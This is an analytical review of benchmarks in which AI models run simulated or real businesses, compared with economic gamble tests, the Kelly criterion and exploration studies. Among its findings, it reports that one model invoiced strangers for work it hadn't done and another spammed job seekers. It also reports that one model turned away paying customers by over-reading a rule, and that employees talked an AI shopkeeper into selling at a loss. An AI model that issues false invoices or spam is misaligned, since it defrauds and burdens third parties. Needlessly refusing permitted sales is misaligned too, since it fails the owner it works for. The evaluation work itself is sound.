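No model beat the rule-based baseline, which ended with $15.8 million, but the baseline had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same seed they used to test the models, and reported the best one. The baseline also advertised on the most effective channel for its customers, while the models had to work out which channel that was from their own sales.

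All the models used their maximum reasoning effort, so CEO-Bench doesn't show how they would have performed with less. Its closest comparison of sizes is between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which share a version number. Fable's best run ended with almost 200 times as much cash, but Anthropic hasn't published either model's size.

### CEO Arena: putting a fixed rule in each seat

When companies share a market, one can do well because its rivals are weak, or badly because a rival starts a price war, so its profit alone doesn't show how much its manager contributed. To address this, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, ran a market of eight companies for 500 simulated days, with a different model managing each one. They then ran it again with a fixed rule in place of one model, keeping the other seven models at the same companies and using the same random seed for the economy.

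If a model's company gains $50,000 and the rule loses $30,000 in the same seat, the model contributed $80,000, because the owner would have been that much worse off using the rule. Yan and colleagues replaced the model with the rule in each of the eight seats in turn. They ran the original line-up and the eight altered ones under three seeds each, for a total of 27 markets.

Substitution doesn't remove every other influence, because the rivals respond to whoever runs the company and can make different decisions even when the same market is run twice.

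The rule itself is very simple. It keeps prices at their starting level, reorders up to fixed amounts and spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and customer support. It never reacts to sales or rivals. Unlike in CEO-Bench, its designers chose it using different seeds from those in the test. The next table gives average profit over all the markets in which each manager took part, and the difference from the rule in the same seat:

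| Manager | Average profit | Difference from the rule in the same seat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 | +$116,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 | +$132,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | +$23,000 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | +$14,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | −$53,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$55,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$327,000 |
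| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$460,000 |

Three models beat the rule on both measures. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat it only in the direct substitution, and fell about $79,000 behind the rule when Yan and colleagues averaged three runs under one of the seeds. Its result therefore seems inconclusive.

The successful models adjusted their spending to demand. Astra repeatedly cut stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on advertising and capacity, sold more, then shrank the company when demand weakened.

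Using only one seed, Yan and colleagues also compared each model with a company that never changed its opening settings. Six models did better than this inactive company, but Sonnet 5 did $132,000 worse and Doubao $338,000 worse.

CEO Arena includes two pairs of models from the same family. GPT-6 Astra earned more on average than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, including in all three runs of the repeated seed. But Sol added more than Astra in the direct substitution. DeepSeek's lower-tier Flash lost less than Pro, as it did in MerchantBench. Each model ran at only one reasoning setting, so none of the three company simulations isolates the effect of reasoning effort or reasoning training.

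### Do the tests rank models alike?

The strongest and weakest models were partly the same across the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol came second in both CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, fourth on the September Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and first in E-Commerce Bench. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in the two tests that included both models. Grok 4.20 came last in both YC-Bench and CEO-Bench.

Other models change places. These seven have taken both Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench:

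| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average | CEO-Bench, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11,313,982 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,327 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | below $7,343 | $2,399,209 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | $12,630,078 |
| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 | bankrupt |

The two rankings would be almost the same without Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is near the bottom of one ranking and at the top of the other, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 only in CEO-Bench.

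Chen and colleagues point out that a vending business can grow steadily once it has good suppliers and products, while the simulated company in CEO-Bench has to invest heavily first. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 before it grew. A model that is good at long-term investment could therefore do better in CEO-Bench. But the type of business may not explain the difference in Fable 5's results, because the two tests used different harnesses and Fable 5 ran at maximum reasoning effort in CEO-Bench but at a "high" setting in Vending-Bench 2.

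Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking is just as inconsistent. It finished close behind Opus 4.6 and ahead of GPT-5.4 in Vending-Bench 2, but far behind both in YC-Bench. It also lost to Gemini 3 Flash in YC-Bench but beat it in CEO-Bench, where Flash went bankrupt every time.

### The same model in a different harness

The harness affected results in CEO-Bench, as it had in MerchantBench. Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' own programming tools. Both models took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less than in the simple harness built for CEO-Bench. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering.

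The best harness may also depend on the model. When He and colleagues gave models their last 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123%. The full-size GPT-5.4 completed over 60% less work, because it issued fewer commands per turn and never started combining routine steps. The gap between the two sizes therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to either model's training.

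This makes progress in real businesses hard to interpret, because their owners usually improve the harness and the model together. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase, when Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them metal cubes at a substantial loss.

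In the second phase, Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It became better at finding goods, setting prices that left a profit and completing sales, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had also changed much else:

- Claudius could see what it had paid for each item. It also got a web browser, customer records, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering.
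- New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent designed and sold custom merchandise, and a third acted as chief executive.
- The business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic says the required research procedure was one of the most effective changes and that the new tools helped. It thinks the merchandise agent also helped, because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

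Anthropic's employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved. Claudius was still easy to mislead. It and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic reports no run of Sonnet 4.5 with the old tools and procedures, or of Sonnet 3.7 with the new ones, so its results can't separate the causes. The newer model may have been essential to making a profit, or the older model may have made a profit too if it had been able to see what its stock cost.

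### Three days with real money

In the most recent real-money test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models worked under the same conditions. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 for each business, or $15,000 across all three models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The models chose what to sell, but they couldn't contact strangers to find customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

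The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130, $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra came first because it lost the least, even though it sold nothing. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that, in Andon Labs' view, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data.

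Fable 5.2 found most of the customers, mainly for building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711 across its five businesses, so it earned roughly 41 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent, compared with about 9 cents for Neon. Fable ranks first by revenue and Astra last, but Astra ranks first by profit.

The ranking by profit could easily have been different. The gap between Astra and Fable is $113 per business, only 1.3 times its standard error. Fable made only two sales of funeral programmes, and Faisal puts the revenue from them at $338. Four more sales at the same average price, with no extra costs, would have moved Fable into first place. The $167 gap between Astra and Neon is about three times its standard error and harder to attribute to chance, but it may only reflect Astra's lower spending.

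Three days is also too short to judge a new business. A company pays for its website and first advertisements immediately, while repeat customers and recommendations come later. Thirty days into its best CEO-Bench run, Fable 5 had much less cash than it started with, so its most profitable strategy would have looked like a failure if the test had ended then. The 15 businesses opened just before Christmas, and the results might differ in another season.

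*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a similar test by Bottleneck Labs, gave seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours each to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, so the test can't rank them by commercial skill. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

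It does show how much running the models can cost. The seven agents spent about $360 on real transactions, while their model fees came to around $2,800. The losses in Make Me a Million-Bench exclude model fees.

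## Choice scores and business results for the same models

No published study seems to have given the same models both a set of gambles and a business test. The closest is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimated each model's preferences from its answers to questions and used them to predict its behavior in games. The comparison covers only the final round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for. Even so, the predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model won for itself.

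*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap. Across seven models, preferences estimated from some of a model's choices predicted an average of 94.4% of its other choices, but did not work as incentives. The choices were about religions, animals, countries and policies, so the result may not apply to money.

The only other evidence comes from pairing results from separate studies, which were not designed for this comparison and used different prompts and settings. The table combines gamble results from Ge et al. and Mikaelson et al. with balances from Vending-Bench 2. The balances for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro.

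| Model | Correlation with expected value | Certainty equivalent for a person (gamble worth 10) | Spread over repeated runs | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 to 1 | – | – | $574 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 to 1 | – | – | $1,473 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 8.34 | – | $8,314 |
| Grok 4.6 | – | – | 0.034 | $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | refused 69% | – | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 9.50 | 0.030 | $9,619 |
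| Claude Opus 5 | – | 7.98 | 0.312 | $11,182 |

### Good gamblers with poor balances

GPT-5.1 chose between gambles almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, yet in the business test it made far less than Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a near-maximiser but finished only $74 above its starting cash.

Andon Labs thinks GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* compares this in passing to ChatGPT's habit of flattering users. A gamble with stated odds can't reveal this weakness, because the odds in the prompt are always true.

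When Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with lists of past payoffs, GPT-5.1 stayed closer to expected value than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and it also earned more in the shop. This is consistent with skill at economic choices carrying over to business, but with only two models, the two rankings would agree half the time even if they were unrelated.

### An unsteady gambler with the best balance

Opus 5's answers to the same gamble varied about ten times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Opus 5 earned $1,563 more. Its caution may not have applied in the shop, where its instructions were to maximise profit.

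Opus 5.5 refused most questions about a person's tokens, and Andon Labs found that it earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, so caution or unsteadiness does not necessarily help a business. But this evidence is also weak, because a safety filter produced the refusals and may never have activated in the shop.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 took the gamble tests, but neither has one of the ten highest balances that Andon Labs lists. If they have played the game, their balances were below $7,343. Kimi K3 was the most cautious of nine models when choosing for a person, and it came last of five in AutoVend. Its mistakes there included repeatedly ordering goods it didn't need, which caution doesn't explain.

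### How little a few models can prove

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Three models have both a spread over repeated runs and a known balance:

| Model | Rank by steadiness | Rank by balance | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
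| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. With only three models, this is no evidence either way about whether steadier models earn less. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two rankings are unrelated. Three models can be ranked in six ways, which give correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. All six are at least 0.5 from zero, so the p-value is 1.

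The correlation also depends on which measure of steadiness we use. If we rank the models by how much the answer format changed their choices, the order is Grok, Sol, Opus, which is the reverse of the order by balance. The correlation becomes −1, with a p-value of 2/6, or 0.33.

In CEO Arena, another business test, the result is the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol was the closest to risk neutrality on the $10 gamble, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash and then Claude Sonnet 5. Their average profits rank in the same order, so the correlation is 1, again with a p-value of 0.33.

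The smallest possible two-sided p-value for a correlation between two rankings is 2 divided by the number of possible orders. For four models that is 2/24, or 0.083, so even identical rankings are not significant at the usual 0.05 level. For five models it is 2/120, or 0.017, but if two neighbouring models swap places in one ranking, the p-value rises to 0.083.

A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts about a simulated world, included 31 models. At one forecast horizon, their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with Epoch AI's general capability index (p = 0.002).

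### Two scores that rise together

Adding older models would enlarge the sample, but newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two skills can improve together across generations even if neither affects the other.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between general capability and release date across 757 models. If skill at gambles and skill at business each followed release date this closely but had no other connection, they would still correlate with each other at about 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88). A researcher who ignored release dates could easily mistake that correlation for strong evidence that one skill transfers to the other.

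OpenAI's models made most of their improvement on gambles before most of their improvement in business. The average certainty equivalent rose by 1.72 tokens between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, then by only 0.20 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. In the business test, GPT-5.1 finished with $1,473, so the step from GPT-4.1 can't have added more than that, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished $8,146 higher than GPT-5.1.

Better choices could still have contributed if they help only once a model can also find suppliers and keep records. But they don't explain the later rise in earnings, since results on the gamble changed so little. Andon Labs' trend line for record balances rises by about $6,600 over the eight months between the two models, so general progress may account for much of GPT's gain.

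Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different tests rise together. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Training a model on gambles would probably also make it better at running a shop in the first case, but could fail to do so in the second. Existing benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

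### Scores near their target

The opposite problem arises when a study includes only leading models, because their choice scores may be tied. Five of Mikaelson and colleagues' nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the small Qwen3-8B, had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50 when choosing for themselves. These tied scores can't predict which of the five would earn more, however different the models' balances are.

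Ranking also exaggerates tiny differences. Sol ranks above Grok 4.6 for steadiness by only 0.004 tokens, and another round of questions could easily reverse their order.

Choosing well may therefore still matter in business, even if choice scores correlate only weakly with business results among leading models. Nearly all of these models may choose well enough and now differ in other skills. Gambles for larger sums, like those in Mikaelson and colleagues' stakes test, separate them better.

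### Do general capability indices predict better?

An index that combines many tests makes it easier to tell models apart. Google DeepMind lists Vending-Bench 2 balances for five models, along with their scores on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index with a score of 65, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026).

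| Model | Intelligence Index | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $9,628 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $16,484 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | $13,718 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | $5,422 |

For Google DeepMind's five models, the rank correlation is 0.7 and the p-value is 0.23. Adding Fable 5.2 lowers the correlation to 0.37. Leaving out both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 raises it to 1. (Fable 5.2's score may come from a slightly later version of the index, but Opus 5.5 gained only one point between versions, so this probably makes little difference.)

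A model's developer explains more of the pattern in earnings than its index score does. All three Claude models earned less than the other three, and Argon made two and a half times as much as Fable 5.1, although its index score was only one point higher. The index also allows very long reasoning. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task.

This is surprising because Epoch AI's analysis of older models, up to about GPT-5, found that Claude models were unusually strong at tasks involving tools and many steps. After general capability, the next pattern in its data was that models relatively strong at those tasks were relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it is a reason to expect some models to do better on one kind of test than the other, because mathematics helps with gambles and using tools helps with running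 a shop.

A high correlation across only five models can be misleading, as the same Google DeepMind table shows. Vending-Bench 2 balances have a rank correlation of 0.9 with both GraphWalks, a test on very long inputs, and Chartography, a test of multimodal understanding. Both tests match the balances better than the Intelligence Index does. Handling long inputs is at least relevant to a year of trading, but understanding images isn't, since the game runs on text.

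In larger comparisons, model rankings on different tests agree broadly but imperfectly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 when they belong to different categories such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. A set of economic choice tests would therefore give a buyer new information only if, among models of similar age, it predicted business results better than a general index does.

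Tests of practical work may predict business results better than choice scores do. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) compared 29 benchmarks with results on long tasks. On systems and software tasks, final scores correlated with skill at building code repositories and using tools to carry out work. The tasks didn't involve running a business, but running a shop also depends on carrying out many steps correctly.

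### An experiment that would settle it

A conclusive study would run both tests in the same harness on versions of the same model with and without reasoning training, such as Ge and colleagues' Olmo and Qwen pairs. Including a small and a large model from each family would separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

Both tests would need to leave room for the two versions to score differently. The gambles should include close choices, large sums and lists of past payoffs, and the prompt should include the instruction to maximise an owner's money, as the shop's prompt does. The shop must also be easy enough for the weaker version to stay in business. If both versions went bankrupt in the first month, their tied balances would hide any difference between them, just as tied gamble scores do.

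The number of runs a study needs depends on how much the results vary. In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was 45.6% of their average. With that much variation, a study would need about 82 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in final assets, or about 13 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a 50% difference. Starting both versions from the same random seeds could reduce these numbers, because both would face the same weather and supplier failures.

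At the fees Andon Labs reports for a simulated year, 164 runs would cost about $17,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $133,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Small open models would probably be cheaper, and researchers can get the versions they need.

Many runs of one pair would still provide little evidence about other models. If the reasoning version won in all five families tested, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.063. If it won in six out of six, the p-value would be 0.031.

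Even then, reasoning training might improve choices between gambles and trading separately. To test whether better choices lead to more money, researchers could train another copy of each conversational model only on gambles, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama 3.1 8B. They could also train a separate copy for just as long on unrelated questions, to check whether any extra training has the same effect.

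The study should also record each model's estimates before it places a large order, including how much it expects to sell and how likely the supplier is to cheat. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) similarly measures a model's attitude to risk separately from its judgement of how large the risk is. A record of these estimates might have explained Fable 5.2's small orders.

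If the copy trained on gambles earned more in the shop than the copy trained on unrelated questions, better choices would be a cause of higher profit. If the gamble-trained copy improved only on gambles, while the reasoning version also earned more in the shop, the reasoning version's extra profit would have to come from something else that reasoning training teaches.

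## Why good single choices need not produce profit

Nobody has run that experiment, but theory and related studies suggest several reasons why a model that nearly always picks the better gamble might still make little money. One of them would apply even if the model knew all the odds and calculated perfectly.

### Bets that compound

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time. A bettor starts with $1,000 and can stake any part of their money on heads at even money each round. Each dollar staked gains 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20 on average, so a larger stake always has a higher expected value. Staking half of their money each time raises expected wealth by 10% a round.

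The bettor's wealth will probably shrink, though. A win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. In a typical 100 rounds, with 60 wins and 40 losses, $1,000 becomes 1,000 × 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰, or about $33. Expected wealth after 100 rounds is $13.8 million, but only because a few extremely lucky sequences pull up the average.

To find the stake that makes typical wealth grow fastest, let f be the fraction staked. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The logarithms of these factors add up, so over many rounds the average growth per round settles at

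g = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

When f is 0.5, g is −0.034, so typical wealth falls by about 3.3% a round. The slope of g is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f). It is zero when 0.6 × (1 − f) = 0.4 × (1 + f), so the best stake is f = 0.2. Typical wealth then grows by 2% a round and reaches about $7,500 after 100 rounds. It shrinks if f is above about 0.39.

Kelly (1956) derived this rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. If each tip is right with probability q, the gambler should stake a fraction 2q − 1 of his capital, or 20% when q is 0.6. Betting everything each time maximises expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing so will go broke with probability one. A gambler who follows the rule will almost surely end up ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction.

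A test that scores single choices by expected value would reward staking everything, since that is the risk-neutral answer for one round of this game. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models often choose by calculating expected value. A bettor who did this in every round would go bankrupt.

People find the game hard too. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each to bet on this same coin for half an hour. The players knew the odds and could keep up to $250. In the paper's simulations, someone who always staked between 10% and 20% of the account would reach the maximum 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% lost everything. Their average stake was within that range, at 15%, but they varied their stakes wildly, and 18 of them bet everything on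 a single flip.

Participants adjusted better in the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They were close to risk neutral when gains added up, but when gains compounded, their choices were close to those of someone with logarithmic utility, which is what Kelly's rule requires.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but not the advice people drew from it. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, a reprint of a 1979 paper), he concedes that a bettor who follows Kelly's rule will almost surely beat him over enough rounds, but he would still rather bet according to his own taste for risk.

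The table shows what four different choosers should stake on the 60% coin. All of them maximise expected utility, so none breaks the axioms.

| Utility of wealth w | Best stake | Change in expected wealth per round | Change in typical wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (risk neutral) | 100% | +20% | ruin at the first loss |
| √w | 38% | +7.7% | +0.1% |
| ln w | 20% | +4.0% | +2.0% |
| −1/w | 10% | +2.0% | +1.5% |

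For each chooser, the best stake is the same whether one round remains or a thousand. So the square-root chooser has no reason to cut the stake to 20% just because the bet is repeated. Kelly's rule follows from expected utility only if utility is logarithmic.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule but agrees with Samuelson on this point. He also agrees that the rule can lead to heavy losses. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14% of the stake. A bettor following the rule ended with more than 100 times the starting money in 166 runs, but in the worst run, $1,000 became $18.

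The stake that does best in the long run can also take many rounds to show its advantage. After 100 rounds with the 60% coin, someone who stakes 20% has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%. After 1,000 rounds the chance is about 94%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that the advantage takes longest to appear in risky situations, and gives many business ventures as an example.

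Staking half is a mistake for an owner who wants steady growth, but it might suit one who would accept probable ruin for a small chance of a fortune. An instruction to maximise the final balance leaves unclear which the owner wants. In CEO-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had a high average, but its typical run ended in bankruptcy.

Compounding probably explains less in a vending business. Kelly made an exception to his rule for a gambler who may bet only one dollar a week and may not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise expected value each time. A vending machine has a limited number of customers, so its owner can't keep reinvesting profits in more stock. The size of each order matters most at the start, when one bad order can use up the $500.

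### Repeated bets on football

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can manage repeated bets themselves. Five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. They had years of match and player data, could write and run programs, and received new results after every matchday. Their goal was to grow their money as fast as possible over the season.

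All five models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

Poor staking made the losses worse, but Grady and colleagues attribute them mainly to poor forecasts. To use Kelly's rule correctly, a bettor must know the true probability of winning, and can profit only by estimating it better than the bookmaker does. If a coin is fair but the bettor believes it comes up heads 60% of the time, staking 20% on heads at even odds, as the rule recommends, makes typical wealth fall by 2% a round. The bookmakers also kept a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor whose forecasts were only as good as theirs would still have lost money.

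A model with no advantage should have bet as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

### Small errors over a long year

Running a business also requires many correct decisions in a row. If a model has a 99% chance of getting through each day without an error, and the days are independent, its chance of an error-free year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or 2.6%. For a model with a 99.9% chance each day, it is 69%. A choice test of 100 questions would barely separate these two models, because the first would make one mistake on average and the second would usually make none.

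But a shop doesn't need an error-free year to make a profit. The cost of an error depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that each error stops the shop from earning anything until the model fixes it. This is how many days of earnings the shop would lose in a year, on average:

| Length of each stoppage | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | less than 1 day |
| 30 days | 82 days | 10 days |
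| Rest of the year | 269 days | 59 days |

A model that makes ten times as many errors but fixes each one within a day loses far less money than a model that never corrects its errors. The 2.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to profit unless errors are permanent.

Results from KellyBench fit this reasoning. Runs in which the model kept updating its forecasts and strategy lost an average of 11.1%, compared with 49.6% for partly adaptive runs and 70.0% for runs in which it never adapted. However, the runs that kept adapting came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest models, which might have lost less even without adapting.

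Some errors lasted a long time because the model didn't detect them. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote six summaries of the "final" season while the season was still going on, and for about 18 matchdays it acted as if the run were over.

Errors aren't independent either, because an agent that misunderstands its warehouse will repeat the mistake, as agents in AutoVend did with impossible delivery requests. A few errors can't be fixed. Another Kimi K2.5 run ended when the model accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

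### Options and odds that nobody states

A question in an economic choice test usually includes everything needed to answer it. One item from *STEER* (2024), for example, offers a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. A shopkeeper might not know that the second option exists. After finding it, they would have to estimate the chance of getting the $45 and decide whether to trust whoever offered it.

Economic choice tests include some questions with unknown odds, such as bets on an urn with an unknown mix of balls. The model can't draw a few balls before betting, so these questions test its attitude to missing information rather than its ability to gather more.

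Getting more information can mean choosing the option that looks worse. Suppose a shop orders 100 cans ten times a year from its current supplier at $1.40 each. A new supplier's cans have a 25% chance of costing $1.00 each and a 75% chance of costing $1.80, including breakages, and the shop can find out which only by placing an order. The new supplier's cans cost $1.60 each on average, so the current supplier is better for a single order.

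Over the year, however, the shop should try the new supplier once. The trial raises the expected cost of the first order by $20, but it has a 25% chance of saving $40 on each of the other nine orders, which is worth $90 on average. The trial is therefore worth $70 on average, although it would be the wrong answer to a battery question about one order.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this skill in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The model chooses among several buttons and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a different average reward, with some random noise.

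With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept pressing the best one they had found. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. All three tried fewer buttons when they couldn't write out their reasoning first.

When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once before choosing freely, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a standard algorithm for the game. Its main weakness was therefore finding out what rewards the buttons gave, much more than using that information. A model like this could do well on economic choice tests and still, when running a business, buy from the first acceptable supplier all year without looking for a better one.

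These models are small and old, and none had the reasoning training of today's leading models. Larger size still helped them avoid one mistake. The smallest model tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even a poor one, while the largest mostly did not.

Newer models are better at part of the task. GPT-5.1 chose well between gambles shown as lists of past payoffs, but it did not have to collect those payoffs itself. In KellyBench, the models had plenty of data but had to identify what was missing from it. Luton Town, newly promoted, had no Premier League matches in the data, and the other two promoted teams had few recent ones. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for such teams. In one run, GLM-5 identified its apparent advantage on Luton as an artefact and stopped betting on the club, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

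Short tests can measure this skill too. A researcher can run the button game in 50 steps, which takes far less compute than simulating a year of trading. The game can't test whether a model recognises a dishonest supplier, but a similar short game could include one.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

A model can also work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied and colleagues measured this by telling the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to use the standard algorithm for the button game. The algorithm scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

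The model correctly identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its written calculations, but after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The model therefore usually stayed with a familiar button even when its calculation favoured an untried one.

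Schmied and colleagues had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models reason in writing before choosing, and used reinforcement learning to reward them for the payoffs they collected. After this training, both models collected more, and the smaller one tried 12% more of the buttons. It tried even more when the training also rewarded it for pressing a new button. The same method raised a small model's average score at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game.

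Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model but trained only the two smaller ones. Still, the smaller models did better after training on the task itself, which suggests that businesses may need models trained to act over many steps, not just to give single answers.

Written reasoning narrows a similar gap in a newer model. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They used the model's internal activations to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not taking the best action given those beliefs.

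Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to what it already represented about the maze. It didn't make the model's beliefs more precise. On positions that Okcu and colleagues had kept out of the training data for their estimates, the share of locations they could read correctly from the activations fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it.

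The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimated values were a poor guide to behaviour. They correctly predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get about 25% right. There is simpler evidence in three cases where the model had chosen to walk into a wall but correctly answered that the wall blocked its path. Okcu and colleagues present these as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the mistake is.

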